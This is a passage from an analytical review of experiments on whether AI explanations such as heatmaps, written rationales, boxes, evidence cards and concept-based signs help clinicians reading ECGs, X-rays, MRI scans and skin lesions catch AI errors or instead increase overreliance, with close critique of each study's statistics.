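When the AI's diagnosis appeared from the start, the marks raised accuracy by 1 point and added 15 seconds. When physicians first read the tracing themselves, the marks raised accuracy by 8 points and added 8 seconds. The shorter times in the last two rows may not include that first reading. Both comparisons are with a proper control, in which physicians saw the diagnosis without marks. The 8-point gain can't be due to a second look at the tracing, because physicians without marks also had one.

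The summary gives no margins of error, so the difference between 1 point and 8 could be partly due to chance. If the difference is real, it suggests physicians who have already formed an opinion are more willing to give it up when they can see where the evidence is.

But the advice was always correct in this experiment too, so the marks would have raised accuracy whether they helped physicians check the diagnosis or merely made them more likely to accept it. The Siena experiment could show readers giving up right answers because it included wrong advice.

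### The same advice, displayed differently

Marks also make the advice more noticeable, which could affect readers regardless of what they show. In *Advancing Medical Decision-Making through Human-AI Collaboration*, Goutier, Dege and colleagues (2025) varied how prominent the advice was without giving any explanations. Their 58 participants classified 16 ECGs, each a 30-second single-lead recording, as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or another rhythm. Suggestions from a simulated AI were hidden, available on request, shown automatically, or already filled in on the answer form.

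For half of the participants, the researchers matched the level to the task. They made suggestions prominent where they expected the AI to do better than a person, and discreet where they expected the opposite. The other half received the same levels at random. Accuracy was 52.4% with matching and 43.5% without. The gain was almost the same on easy tracings (75.4% against 66.9%) as on difficult ones (29.3% against 20.3%).

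The result from Goutier and colleagues is encouraging but much less certain than it looks. They report a p-value below 0.0035 from a one-sided test that pools all the judgements. Treating the 58 × 16 = 928 answers as independent gives almost exactly that value. If answers from the same participant had a correlation of 0.1, as in the calculation for Bauer's trial, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.04 and the usual two-sided one about 0.09.

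Few of the participants were people a hospital would rely on to read ECGs. Twenty-five were paramedics, five were medical students, four were medical staff and 24 had other backgrounds. On the difficult tracings, both groups scored below the one in three expected from guessing. The researchers don't report how often participants followed wrong suggestions, so the gain could have come from accepting more correct suggestions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

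A hospital would also struggle to do the matching. Goutier and colleagues sorted the tracings by how regular the heartbeats were compared with what is typical for each rhythm, and counted every "other rhythm" tracing as difficult. This sorting requires knowing the correct rhythm. With a new patient, the software would have to estimate from the tracing alone whether its prediction or the doctor's was more likely to be right.

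The experiment still matters for heatmaps because it suggests that prominence alone can change readers' answers. In Bauer's trial, the highlights add colour as well as information about the model. If the group with highlights accepts more wrong predictions, the cause might be which parts of the tracing are highlighted, or only that the colour makes the prediction harder to ignore. To test this, a third group could see highlights of the same size and brightness in places unrelated to the prediction. If this group accepted wrong predictions as often as the group with real highlights, the information in the heatmap would not explain the effect.

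Another option is to change the advice itself. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists simulated advice as either a single diagnosis or a set of possible diagnoses. For the man with pericarditis, a set might contain both infarction and pericarditis, so the doctor would know which conditions she has to distinguish between. Sets improved accuracy, particularly in complex cases (Cohen's d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and values around 0.5 count as medium.

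Written explanations improved accuracy further (d = 0.62). This looks more favourable than the Siena result, where the text made little difference to accuracy, but the figure combines right and wrong advice, so it may include the same trade-off. Sets also change what counts as an error, because a set that includes both diagnoses is right for a patient with either one. The cardiologists who saw sets may therefore have seen fewer cases where the advice left out the correct diagnosis.

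### New reader studies without an unexplained condition

Most other recent ECG studies compare readers with and without AI, and don't include explanations. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists looked for heart muscle disease on ECGs, first alone and then with a model's probability and diagnosis. Their average accuracy was 64.6% alone and rose with the model's help. The model's own accuracy was 82.9%, so the cardiologists could have improved just by deferring to it more often. A trial registration reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs* describes a trial with a planned enrolment of 710, which compares specialists who see an AI's suggestion that a tracing is normal with specialists who don't. It lists no group that would see an explanation.

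*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review from July 2026, concludes that clinicians often regard ECG heatmaps as reassurance after the fact, and that the heatmaps rarely change decisions. In *From signal to bedside*, a letter responding to the Utrecht study of attribution methods, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) argue that better methods alone won't turn explanations into useful clinical support. Both views are plausible, but the review's rests largely on usability studies, which are weaker evidence because clinicians describe how a display affected them. Physicians in Würzburg said the marks were hard to ignore, which suggests that marks may influence decisions. No public ECG experiment appears to have compared a real model's wrong predictions with and without its heatmap, so the better evidence on heatmaps has to come from other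 kinds of medical image.

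## Radiology experiments with heatmaps and written explanations

Radiology researchers have run several versions of the experiment that is missing for ECGs. Most use chest X-rays, the most common radiological examination in the world. Doctors without radiology training often have to read them at night and at weekends, so a tool that explains its readings would clearly be useful. The experiments differ a lot in how much they reveal about wrong predictions, and one of the clearest gains comes from an experiment with no wrong predictions.

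### Gains measured without the errors

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues sent eight chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although a radiologist had prepared all of it.

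The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant, but they were right so often that they had little room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, the non-radiologists were right in 87% of cases, compared with 88% for radiologists given advice without arrows from a supposed colleague.

However, all the advice was correct, and the researchers measured accuracy only by whether physicians agreed with the proposed diagnosis. A physician who agreed with all eight diagnoses without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arrows led physicians to accept more wrong advice.

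Gaube and colleagues say they left out wrong advice because one or two errors among eight cases might have convinced participants that the adviser was incompetent. In their earlier experiment, which used the same X-rays without arrows, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that these participants would have failed too. Their result is still useful evidence on underreliance, because fewer non-radiologists rejected a correct diagnosis when arrows showed them where to look than when they had only a written explanation.

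The analysis excluded two of the eight X-rays, one because of a technical fault and the other because the chest was normal and there was nothing for an arrow to mark. A model that wrongly calls an X-ray normal would also give its reader an image with no arrow.

Even when a study includes wrong predictions, an average over all cases can hide their effect. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three steps. They were right in 82.5% of cases alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% once they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from the last step equals one extra correct scan for every five surgeons and was not significant. As with the explanations in Siena, the surgeons also got another look at the case when they received the heatmap. The review rates this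 as one of only eight studies, out of about 51, with a low risk of bias, but it doesn't report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

### Heatmaps beside wrong advice

The paper on the Siena ECG experiment also reports a study of knee scans which, unlike the ECG experiment, has a proper comparison condition where the AI's advice came without an explanation. Cabitza and colleagues asked 12 Italian radiologists to look for ligament damage and other abnormalities on 240 MRI scans, with help from a simulated AI that was correct on 80% of them. The radiologists gave their own answer before seeing the advice for half of the scans, and saw the advice from the start for the other half. In each half, 60 scans came with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and 60 with the advice alone. The table shows average accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

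| Display | Four less expert readers | Eight more expert readers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 77% ± 3 | 81% ± 3 |
| Own answer, then advice | 84% ± 4 | 85% ± 3 |
| Own answer, then advice with heatmap | 73% ± 5 | 80% ± 5 |
| Advice from the start | 81% ± 3 | 85% ± 5 |
| Advice with heatmap from the start | 83% ± 3 | 86% ± 2 |

Accuracy was lowest among the less expert readers who answered first and then saw the AI's advice with a heatmap. They were right in 73% of cases, compared with 84% when the advice came without a heatmap, a difference of about seven scans out of 60. They also did worse than they had alone, even though the AI was right more often than they were. When readers saw the advice from the start, the heatmaps made almost no difference.

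The 11-point loss is large, but it comes from only four radiologists and may not be reliable. The researchers compared displays with a signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each reader's score. With four readers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, even if all four get worse, so no result from this group could have been significant. Across all 12 radiologists, the overall effect of heatmaps had a p-value of 0.095, and none of the comparisons between individual displays was significant.

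I also find it suspicious that the readers fell below their unaided accuracy. The heatmaps may have led them to abandon right answers, or the 60 scans with heatmaps may have been harder. The radiologists saw the scans in random order, but the paper doesn't describe rotating the scans between displays, which would have ruled out a difference in difficulty. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers produced a heatmap for a wrong diagnosis. The advice was simulated, but Grad-CAM needs a network that has made a prediction.

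The readers' changes of mind are better evidence of harm. In the human-first half, radiologists with heatmaps were significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. They were also significantly less likely to reach the right answer when they and the AI had both been wrong. These are the only two ways to end up right after wrong advice, so error detection almost certainly fell as well. In the ECG part of the paper, readers gave up right answers but also accepted more corrections. Cabitza and colleagues report no such increase in accepted corrections for the knee scans, which is consistent with the fall in accuracy. If the AI's errors were spread evenly over the displays, each reader saw about 12 of them with a heatmap after giving an initial answer, or about 144 readings across all readers.

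*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that tested heatmaps in conditions that should have favoured them. The researchers deliberately included some models that had learned the wrong thing. The 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the airways and lungs) had caused the failure. They saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see these predictions with or without heatmaps.

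Accuracy without AI was 73%. According to The Hospitalist, the standard model raised it by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, according to a summary of the paper by Patient Safety Learning (2023). Heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, but the difference was not significant.

The heatmaps clearly showed what was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that looked at low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on why someone can't breathe. People who argue for heatmaps often have this situation in mind, in which the heatmap highlights something irrelevant that the model has used and the doctor sees that the prediction is worthless. Yet even if the 2.3-point improvement is real, the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of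 the loss.

The clinicians may not have seen colour on a bone as a reason to reject a diagnosis. A heatmap is blurry, the ribs lie over the lungs, and someone who has never trained a network may not know that networks take such shortcuts. The clinicians may also have paid little attention to the X-ray because the symptoms and laboratory results had already persuaded them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which matters because training might help with the first but wouldn't help with the second.

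The percentages average over the three judgements required for each patient, so they are not error detection rates. The two patients assessed without AI always came first, so practice could explain part of any change from the 73%. Neither problem affects the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, which is the one relevant to explanations.

### Different explanations for the same wrong advice

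Another chest X-ray experiment compared two kinds of visual explanation. Its 220 participants were physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight X-rays, and the AI advice was wrong for two of them. The X-rays seem to be the same ones Gaube and colleagues used. One group saw a local explanation, a box drawn around the area that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other saw a prototype-based explanation, a typical example of the proposed diagnosis shown beside the patient's X-ray. The AI was simulated, and radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation.

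| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box was clearly better when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians caught only about a quarter of the errors with either explanation. They also sided with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the AI without checking it.

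No physician saw the advice without one of the two explanations. When the advice was right, the 7.5-point advantage for boxes could therefore mean that boxes help physicians, that example images hinder them, or both. The figures for wrong advice likewise don't show whether physicians would have caught more errors without an explanation. They come from 191 readings with boxes and 238 with example images, so the 2.5-point difference between them has a margin of error of at least 8 points either way.

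The errors also varied in how hard they were to catch. When the AI mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, 8 of 58 physicians reached the right diagnosis. When it mistook pneumonia for congestion in the lung's veins, 24 of 45 did. The experiment included only eight errors, so replacing one or two of them could change the average more than replacing the explanation.

The fullest comparison, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), includes AI advice without an explanation. The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays in four batches of 20. In one batch, they saw only the AI's suggested finding, such as "pneumonia". The other three batches added a Grad-CAM heatmap, a short written explanation, or both. The researchers randomized the order of the batches and presented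 each as a different AI system so that participants' opinions of one would not affect how they judged the next.

The suggestions and explanations came from a real network that had learned to write explanations from sentences in hospital radiology reports, so they read like a radiologist's report, including the usual phrases for certainty and doubt. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the network was right about 70% of them. Readers said whether the suggested finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They could be right just by rejecting a wrong suggestion, whereas readers in Siena also had to supply the correct diagnosis. Readers made roughly 500 readings of wrong suggestions with each display, nearly twice as many as in the whole Siena experiment.

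Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the network was wrong, readers who saw text alone were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less often than those who saw both. Readers who saw text alone agreed with the network in 67.3% of all cases, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations.

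The harm from text explanations barely showed in average accuracy. Readers accepted wrong suggestions nearly 7 percentage points more often with text than with the other two explanations. Because 30% of suggestions were wrong, this accounts for about 2 of the 3.5 extra points of agreement. The other 1.5 points must come from right suggestions. Accuracy therefore gained about 1.5 points and lost about 2, leaving it nearly unchanged.

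Kayser and colleagues conclude that text leads to overreliance. They are probably right, but the most direct comparison, between text and no explanation, gives weaker evidence than their abstract suggests. The 6.2- and 7.3-point differences are relative to other explanations. They report a significant loss relative to no explanation only when the network's suggestion was wrong and the text was comparatively accurate. In those cases, readers were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the network. The p-values in the main text are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and several are just under 0.05.

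On average, readers ranked text explanations first, followed by text with a heatmap, no explanation, and a heatmap alone. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network had made all the predictions. A hospital that chose its display by asking its doctors would have picked the one that left them most vulnerable to the network's errors. Readers also took longer with text, spending 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 with no explanation.

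### True statements behind a wrong diagnosis

The quality of the explanations is the part of this experiment that matters most for ECGs. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct, separately from whether the suggested finding was right.

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median score and named the four combinations.

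| | Explanation in the lower half | Explanation in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | revealing | misleading |
| Network right | confusing | convincing |

They give an example of each. When the network wrongly suggested atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung), its explanations were poor, and readers who saw them caught the error more often than those who saw only the suggestion. When it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, its explanations scored highly and readers accepted the suggestion. Poor explanations made readers doubt a correct finding of aspiration, while good ones, especially written ones, made them accept a correct finding of pneumonia.

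The same pattern held across the experiment. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the misleading and confusing cases, where the quality of the explanation pointed readers the wrong way. In the revealing and convincing cases, readers were right about 77% of the time with no explanation, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with a heatmap and text. Text on its own gave 76.5%, slightly less than nothing at all. (These percentages come from adding up the differences in the paper, which also gives a smaller gain of 4.3 points for the combination in another passage.)

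Text alone seems to have persuaded readers whether or not it was any good. When the network was right but the explanation was poor, readers with text were more accurate than those with a heatmap, because the explanation's mistakes put them off less. This may be because a sentence about "patchy opacity in the left lower zone" sounds equally plausible whether or not the opacity exists, and a reader has to check the image to find out. With a heatmap beside the text, a reader can see at once if the sentence doesn't match the coloured region. This would explain why the combination worked best, although the researchers didn't test the mechanism.

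Developers try to make explanations more accurate, but this result implies that greater accuracy can do harm as well as good. If a network always described the image correctly, even when it misdiagnosed the patient, the explanations that would have revealed its mistakes would mislead clinicians instead.

Kayser and colleagues report that their network's wrong suggestions tended to come with much less correct explanations, so a clinic would see more revealing and convincing cases than misleading and confusing ones. They chose their X-rays to cover the whole range of scores evenly, so their sample can't show how many more. But their results do give a rough idea of how many good cases are needed for explanations to raise accuracy. If a heatmap adds 2 points in the good cases and takes away 5 in the bad ones, more than 5 out of every 7 cases have to be good. With text added, the gain is larger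 and the loss smaller, so fewer than half would be enough. Both thresholds are for accuracy, not error detection.

The sorting has a weakness, because an X-ray with a good heatmap and a poor text could count as revealing for one display and misleading for another. The unexplained condition had no explanations to score, so the researchers sorted its X-rays by the average score for the other three displays. The study therefore compared the four displays on partly different X-rays. The statistical model reduces this problem by allowing for differences in difficulty, but the comparison is still less reliable than the ones based only on whether the network was right.

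This result is also compatible with the finding from the biased models. A heatmap that colours an elderly patient's bones is about as revealing as a heatmap can be, so judging by Kayser and colleagues' experiment, it should have helped. Heatmaps alone gave about 2 points in the favourable cases of that experiment and 2.3 points with the biased models. Both figures are consistent with a small benefit, much smaller than the harm from a wrong prediction. Kayser and colleagues' readers also had more reason to study the explanations, because they had to rate the usefulness of each one and the best fifth of readers earned double pay.

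### Sending readers back to the image

People reading an image can check an explanation only by looking at the image again, and until recently few experiments recorded whether they did. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked 12 UK radiographers, trained to write diagnoses from X-rays, about a model's heatmaps and then about its readings of arm and hand X-rays. The radiographers trusted the system more when its heatmap matched where they had already located the problem, and hardly any said they would change their diagnosis.

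Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, used eye tracking to measure where participants looked. The 56 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. A simulated AI gave its opinion and was wrong six times. Half of the participants could click a button to open an "evidence card", which told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. The card had no heatmap and no further verdict.

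An eye tracker counted how often participants looked back and forth between the AI's opinion and the X-ray. When the AI was wrong, they did so 8.5 times per X-ray with the card available and 6.0 times without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds with the card and 4.3 seconds without it. Both increases were significantly larger when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so a general slowdown from the card doesn't explain them.

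The effect on their decisions was much less certain. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Each group had 28 people who each judged six pieces of wrong advice, so the difference is about nine judgments out of 168 and could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues are right not to call it an improvement in diagnosis. The physicians in Würzburg also looked longer at the marked parts of the ECG without becoming reliably more accurate.

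One reason for the small difference may be that participants usually didn't open the card. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the advice by opening the card or zooming in on the image. When the advice was wrong, the card group did so in only 37.5% of cases, compared with 28.6% in the other group. Showing the card automatically would solve this, though readers might then skim it as they do other text on the screen.

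The card is an unusual explanation because it describes the signs of the condition, not the model's reasons for diagnosing it. It would read the same whether the prediction was right or wrong, so readers can't use its quality to spot an error. But it also can't repeat the model's mistake. A text that reported fluid at the base of the lung would add a false statement to a false diagnosis, while the card only lists fluid as a sign to check for.

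### From an image to a tracing

Some of these findings should carry over to ECGs better than others, because radiology images and ECGs give a reader different things to check. A lung nodule, a fracture or a torn ligament has a location, so the reader can look at the place a box or an arrow marks and see whether the abnormality is there. This is probably why boxes and arrows worked so well with correct advice, since the reader may have missed the spot before.

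Many ECG diagnoses depend on timing. A heatmap for first-degree atrioventricular block can colour the stretch from the P wave to the QRS complex, but it would look almost the same for a normal interval of 0.18 seconds and a prolonged one of 0.22 seconds. At the usual paper speed, the two differ by 1 millimetre. The reader has to measure the interval, and colour doesn't make that easier. In atrial fibrillation, the evidence is the uneven gaps between beats across the whole ten-second recording, but colour on each QRS complex marks only the beats.

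Other diagnoses depend on comparing leads. The patient with pericarditis had raised ST segments in almost every lead, so a heatmap that marked only three of them would be accurate about each one but still suggest an infarction. A radiologist who sees a box around part of a lung can also see the rest of the lung beside it, but an ECG reader who sees lead II highlighted must know which leads are on the opposite side and find them.

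An irrelevant explanation is also harder to recognise on an ECG than on a chest image. Anyone with medical training can see that a highlighted bone is outside the lungs, but a highlight in an unexpected ECG lead could be a mistake or a real finding, as with the maps that emphasized aVL. If clinicians gained so little from heatmaps that highlighted bones, there is little reason to expect them to gain more from ones that highlight the wrong lead. The main exception is noise, since a highlighted wobble in the baseline would be about as suspicious as a highlighted bone.

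The difference is a matter of degree, though. Heart failure and chronic lung disease, two of the diagnoses in the experiment with biased models, change the appearance of the whole chest. Kayser and colleagues included fluid overload and pulmonary oedema (fluid within the lungs), which are often just as widespread. Results for these conditions are a better guide to ECGs than results for nodules or knee ligaments. Some ECG signs are also local, such as a Q wave in one group of leads, and a mark on the tracing could work for those much as an arrow does on an X-ray.

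Text should suit an ECG better than an X-ray because it can state things a heatmap can't, such as "Interval from P wave to QRS complex 0.24 seconds", which a doctor can check with a ruler in a few seconds. But text was also the form of explanation that made readers accept more wrong suggestions on X-rays, and true statements about ECG signs can easily mislead. For example, a model that mistakes pericarditis for an infarction can often describe the raised ST segments correctly. I expect more of an AI-ECG model's errors to come with misleading explanations than with revealing ones, in the terms of Kayser and colleagues. Cardiologists could check this fairly easily by rating a model's explanations for a few hundred of its mistakes.

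On an ECG, the natural equivalent of the combination that did best on X-rays is a written measurement with the interval or ST segment marked on the tracing. One ECG experiment has already added marks to a written diagnosis, but all of its advice was correct, so it could not test whether the marks help doctors catch errors. An evidence card would also be simple to adapt. For a suspected infarction of the lower wall, it could include prompts to look for ST depression in aVL and to count the leads with raised ST segments. If the doctor opened the card for the man with pericarditis and followed the prompts, they would find no ST depression in aVL and raised ST segments in nearly all leads.

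## Dermatology experiments on melanoma and other skin lesions

Dermatologists have already tested AI explanations that combine a written diagnostic sign with a mark on the image. They often face the difficult task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus, or ordinary mole, on magnified photographs of the skin. When those are the only two answers, a reader who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right diagnosis. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of most ECG studies, if the researchers report wrong predictions separately.

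### Three kinds of support and a test with faulty advice

In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues published an experiment with 302 clinicians that compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. As Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler describe in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, the clinicians diagnosed pigmented skin lesions in an online game, first alone and then with AI. The AI provided either a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar images it had retrieved.

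Only the probabilities for each diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate. The similar images were the closest of the three to an explanation, but they took more time and thought, and clinicians tended to ignore them as the game went on. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a later experiment in which multiple probabilities also helped, raising the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. The model alone scored 81%, so the clinicians could have done about as well by accepting every prediction.

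Tschandl and colleagues also tested wrong advice. Whenever the AI favoured the correct diagnosis, they switched its probabilities so that a random incorrect one ranked first. Both novices and experts became less accurate than they had been without AI. The researchers' post gives no separate figures for the two groups, so it doesn't show whether expertise reduced the harm. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler suggest that clinicians must trust the AI to benefit from good advice, but that this trust also makes them vulnerable to bad advice.

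The faulty advice always came as probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether similar images would have helped clinicians catch it. A random wrong diagnosis may also be easier to reject than a real network's mistake, which often somewhat resembles the correct diagnosis.

In another part of the project, a heatmap proved indirectly useful. The AI was much better than experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, which are patches of sun-damaged skin. Grad-CAM maps showed that these predictions depended unusually heavily on the skin around the lesion. The researchers suspected that the clue was sun damage, which doctors overlook when they concentrate on the lesion. They taught medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, which didn't require interpreting a heatmap, and the students' overall accuracy improved.

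### A sign the reader can look for

A dermatologist who sees only a heatmap has to guess which feature in the marked area the AI used. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the "interpretability gap" in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. If the map marks the lower left of a lesion and she finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the AI used that feature, but it may have used a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

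Their own AI presents its explanations in dermatologists' terms. A neural network first estimates which signs on a list are present, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". The software then reports melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs. The display names the signs and outlines the areas where Grad-CAM locates them. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected ordinary heatmaps because the colours hid the lesion.

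The reader can check this explanation against the image. Suppose the AI reports melanoma because of grey patterns and black dots, but she finds no dots inside the outline. Only one of the two signs is left, so the AI's own rule no longer supports melanoma. The words also describe a real step in the calculation, unlike a justification written afterwards, but they do not show how the network detects each sign.

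*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

A hypothetical ECG equivalent might be "ST elevation in V2–V4 with reciprocal depression". It would give the doctor a second sign to look for, reciprocal depression, which was missing in the 25-year-old with chest pain.

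Clinical vocabulary alone isn't enough. The explanations in Siena also used cardiologists' language, and readers still abandoned correct answers after seeing them.

Dermatologists also often disagree about which signs matter in a lesion. Chanda and colleagues measured how far two lists of signs overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{number of shared signs}}{\text{signs in the first list} + \text{signs in the second list}}$$

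When pairs of clinicians explained the same lesion, the signs they listed had an average overlap of only 0.28, where two lists of two signs with one in common would have an overlap of 0.5. The overlap between the AI and the clinicians was almost the same, at 0.27. A clinician who can't see the grey patterns named in the AI's explanation may therefore reasonably suppose that a colleague would see them. ST depression on an electrocardiogram should be easier to check because the clinician can measure it.

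### Accuracy, confidence and trust among 116 clinicians

Chanda and colleagues tested their system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat. In the first phase, they worked without AI, chose the signs that supported their diagnosis and marked them on the image. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with the AI's prediction. After at least two more weeks, they diagnosed them again with both the prediction and its explanation. The researchers didn't tell them the lesions were the same. Seven of the 116 joined only for the second and third phases.

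In the second phase, clinicians saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations, a condition that many studies lack. The table combines the published results with more detailed figures from the paper's 2023 preprint. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that clinicians diagnosed correctly. Ratings run from 1 to 10.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
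|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed correctly | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi diagnosed correctly | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's decision | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |

The AI's prediction raised accuracy by about 6 points, and the explanation added another 0.9, which was not significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, clinicians diagnosed more of the melanomas correctly but fewer of the nevi. The gain on melanomas might seem worth the loss on nevi, since missing a melanoma is the worse mistake.

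But clinicians could also answer "nevus (excise)", meaning they thought the lesion was harmless but would remove it anyway. If these answers count as removals, clinicians would have removed 90.3% of the melanomas without explanations and 90.5% with them. With explanations, they would also have removed about three more of every 100 nevi. The explanations therefore changed clinicians' diagnoses of the melanomas more than their decisions to remove them.

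Confidence and trust both rose significantly with explanations, but by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The paper reports increases of 12.25% for confidence and 17.52% for trust, but the averages in the table rose by less than 4%. The researchers probably got the larger figures by averaging percentage changes for individual images. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25% even though the average rating is still 3.

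Chanda and colleagues analysed wrong AI predictions separately. Clinicians agreed with 63% of these predictions without explanations and 67.9% with explanations. There were only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting a wrong prediction meant choosing the correct one, and error detection therefore fell from 37% to about 32%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.126), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 points fewer accepted errors to 10.9 points more. Each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions in each phase, so the study could easily have missed a real harm, but it found no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

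Overall agreement with the AI rose by 2.4 points, which was significant. The study's images came from the AI's test set, where the AI was right about 81% of the lesions. The 4.8-point rise on the 19% it got wrong therefore accounts for about 0.9 of the 2.4 points, or more than a third of the extra agreement.

Some of the clinicians who agreed with a wrong prediction had probably made the same mistake alone. Of the 116 clinicians, 109 had already diagnosed the lesions without help, so their data can be used to separate these cases from those in which the AI misled them. The researchers have made the pseudonymised data public, so someone could still calculate how often explanations led clinicians to abandon a right answer. The result would be less precise because the two diagnoses were weeks apart, and people sometimes change their minds without advice.

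### Trust and shared reasons

Clinicians might trust an explanation more when it gives the reasons they would have given themselves. To test this, Chanda and colleagues compared the signs the AI cited with those each clinician had chosen in the first phase, using only cases where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis. Trust was slightly higher when the signs overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.087. As a check, they repeated the analysis with trust ratings from the second phase, before clinicians had seen the AI's reasons, and found no significant correlation.

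The correlation between shared reasons and trust was stronger when the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma (0.23) and slightly negative when both diagnosed a nevus (−0.10). The AI's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a label for a mole that resembles a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training data had used it for most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. Even for melanoma, a correlation of 0.23 means that shared reasons accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. These correlations also concern the level of trust with explanations, so they don't show that each clinician's trust rose more when the explanation matched.

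Trust depended far more on whether clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. These trust ratings partly measure agreement, and the 2.4-percentage-point rise in agreement would by itself raise average trust by about 0.07, more than a quarter of the observed increase.

Agreement between a clinician's reasons and the AI's explanation is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. If both misclassify a harmless mole as a melanoma, they may well have relied on the same misleading sign. The explanation would then match her reasoning and increase her trust in the wrong diagnosis.

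The AI's text also indicated uncertainty, by describing either "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of a sign, but clinicians seem to have made little use of this. Their trust in the AI was 6.95 when there was strong evidence of at least one sign and 6.96 when every sign had only "some evidence". Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly lower in the uncertain cases (7.69 against 7.82), so the wording may have had some effect on how they judged the lesion.

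### What eye tracking added

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the same group had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, with only the AI's prediction. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists diagnosed the same lesions with the prediction and an explanation. A webcam tracked the eyes of 51 of them, and the other 25 wore a more precise eye-tracking device.

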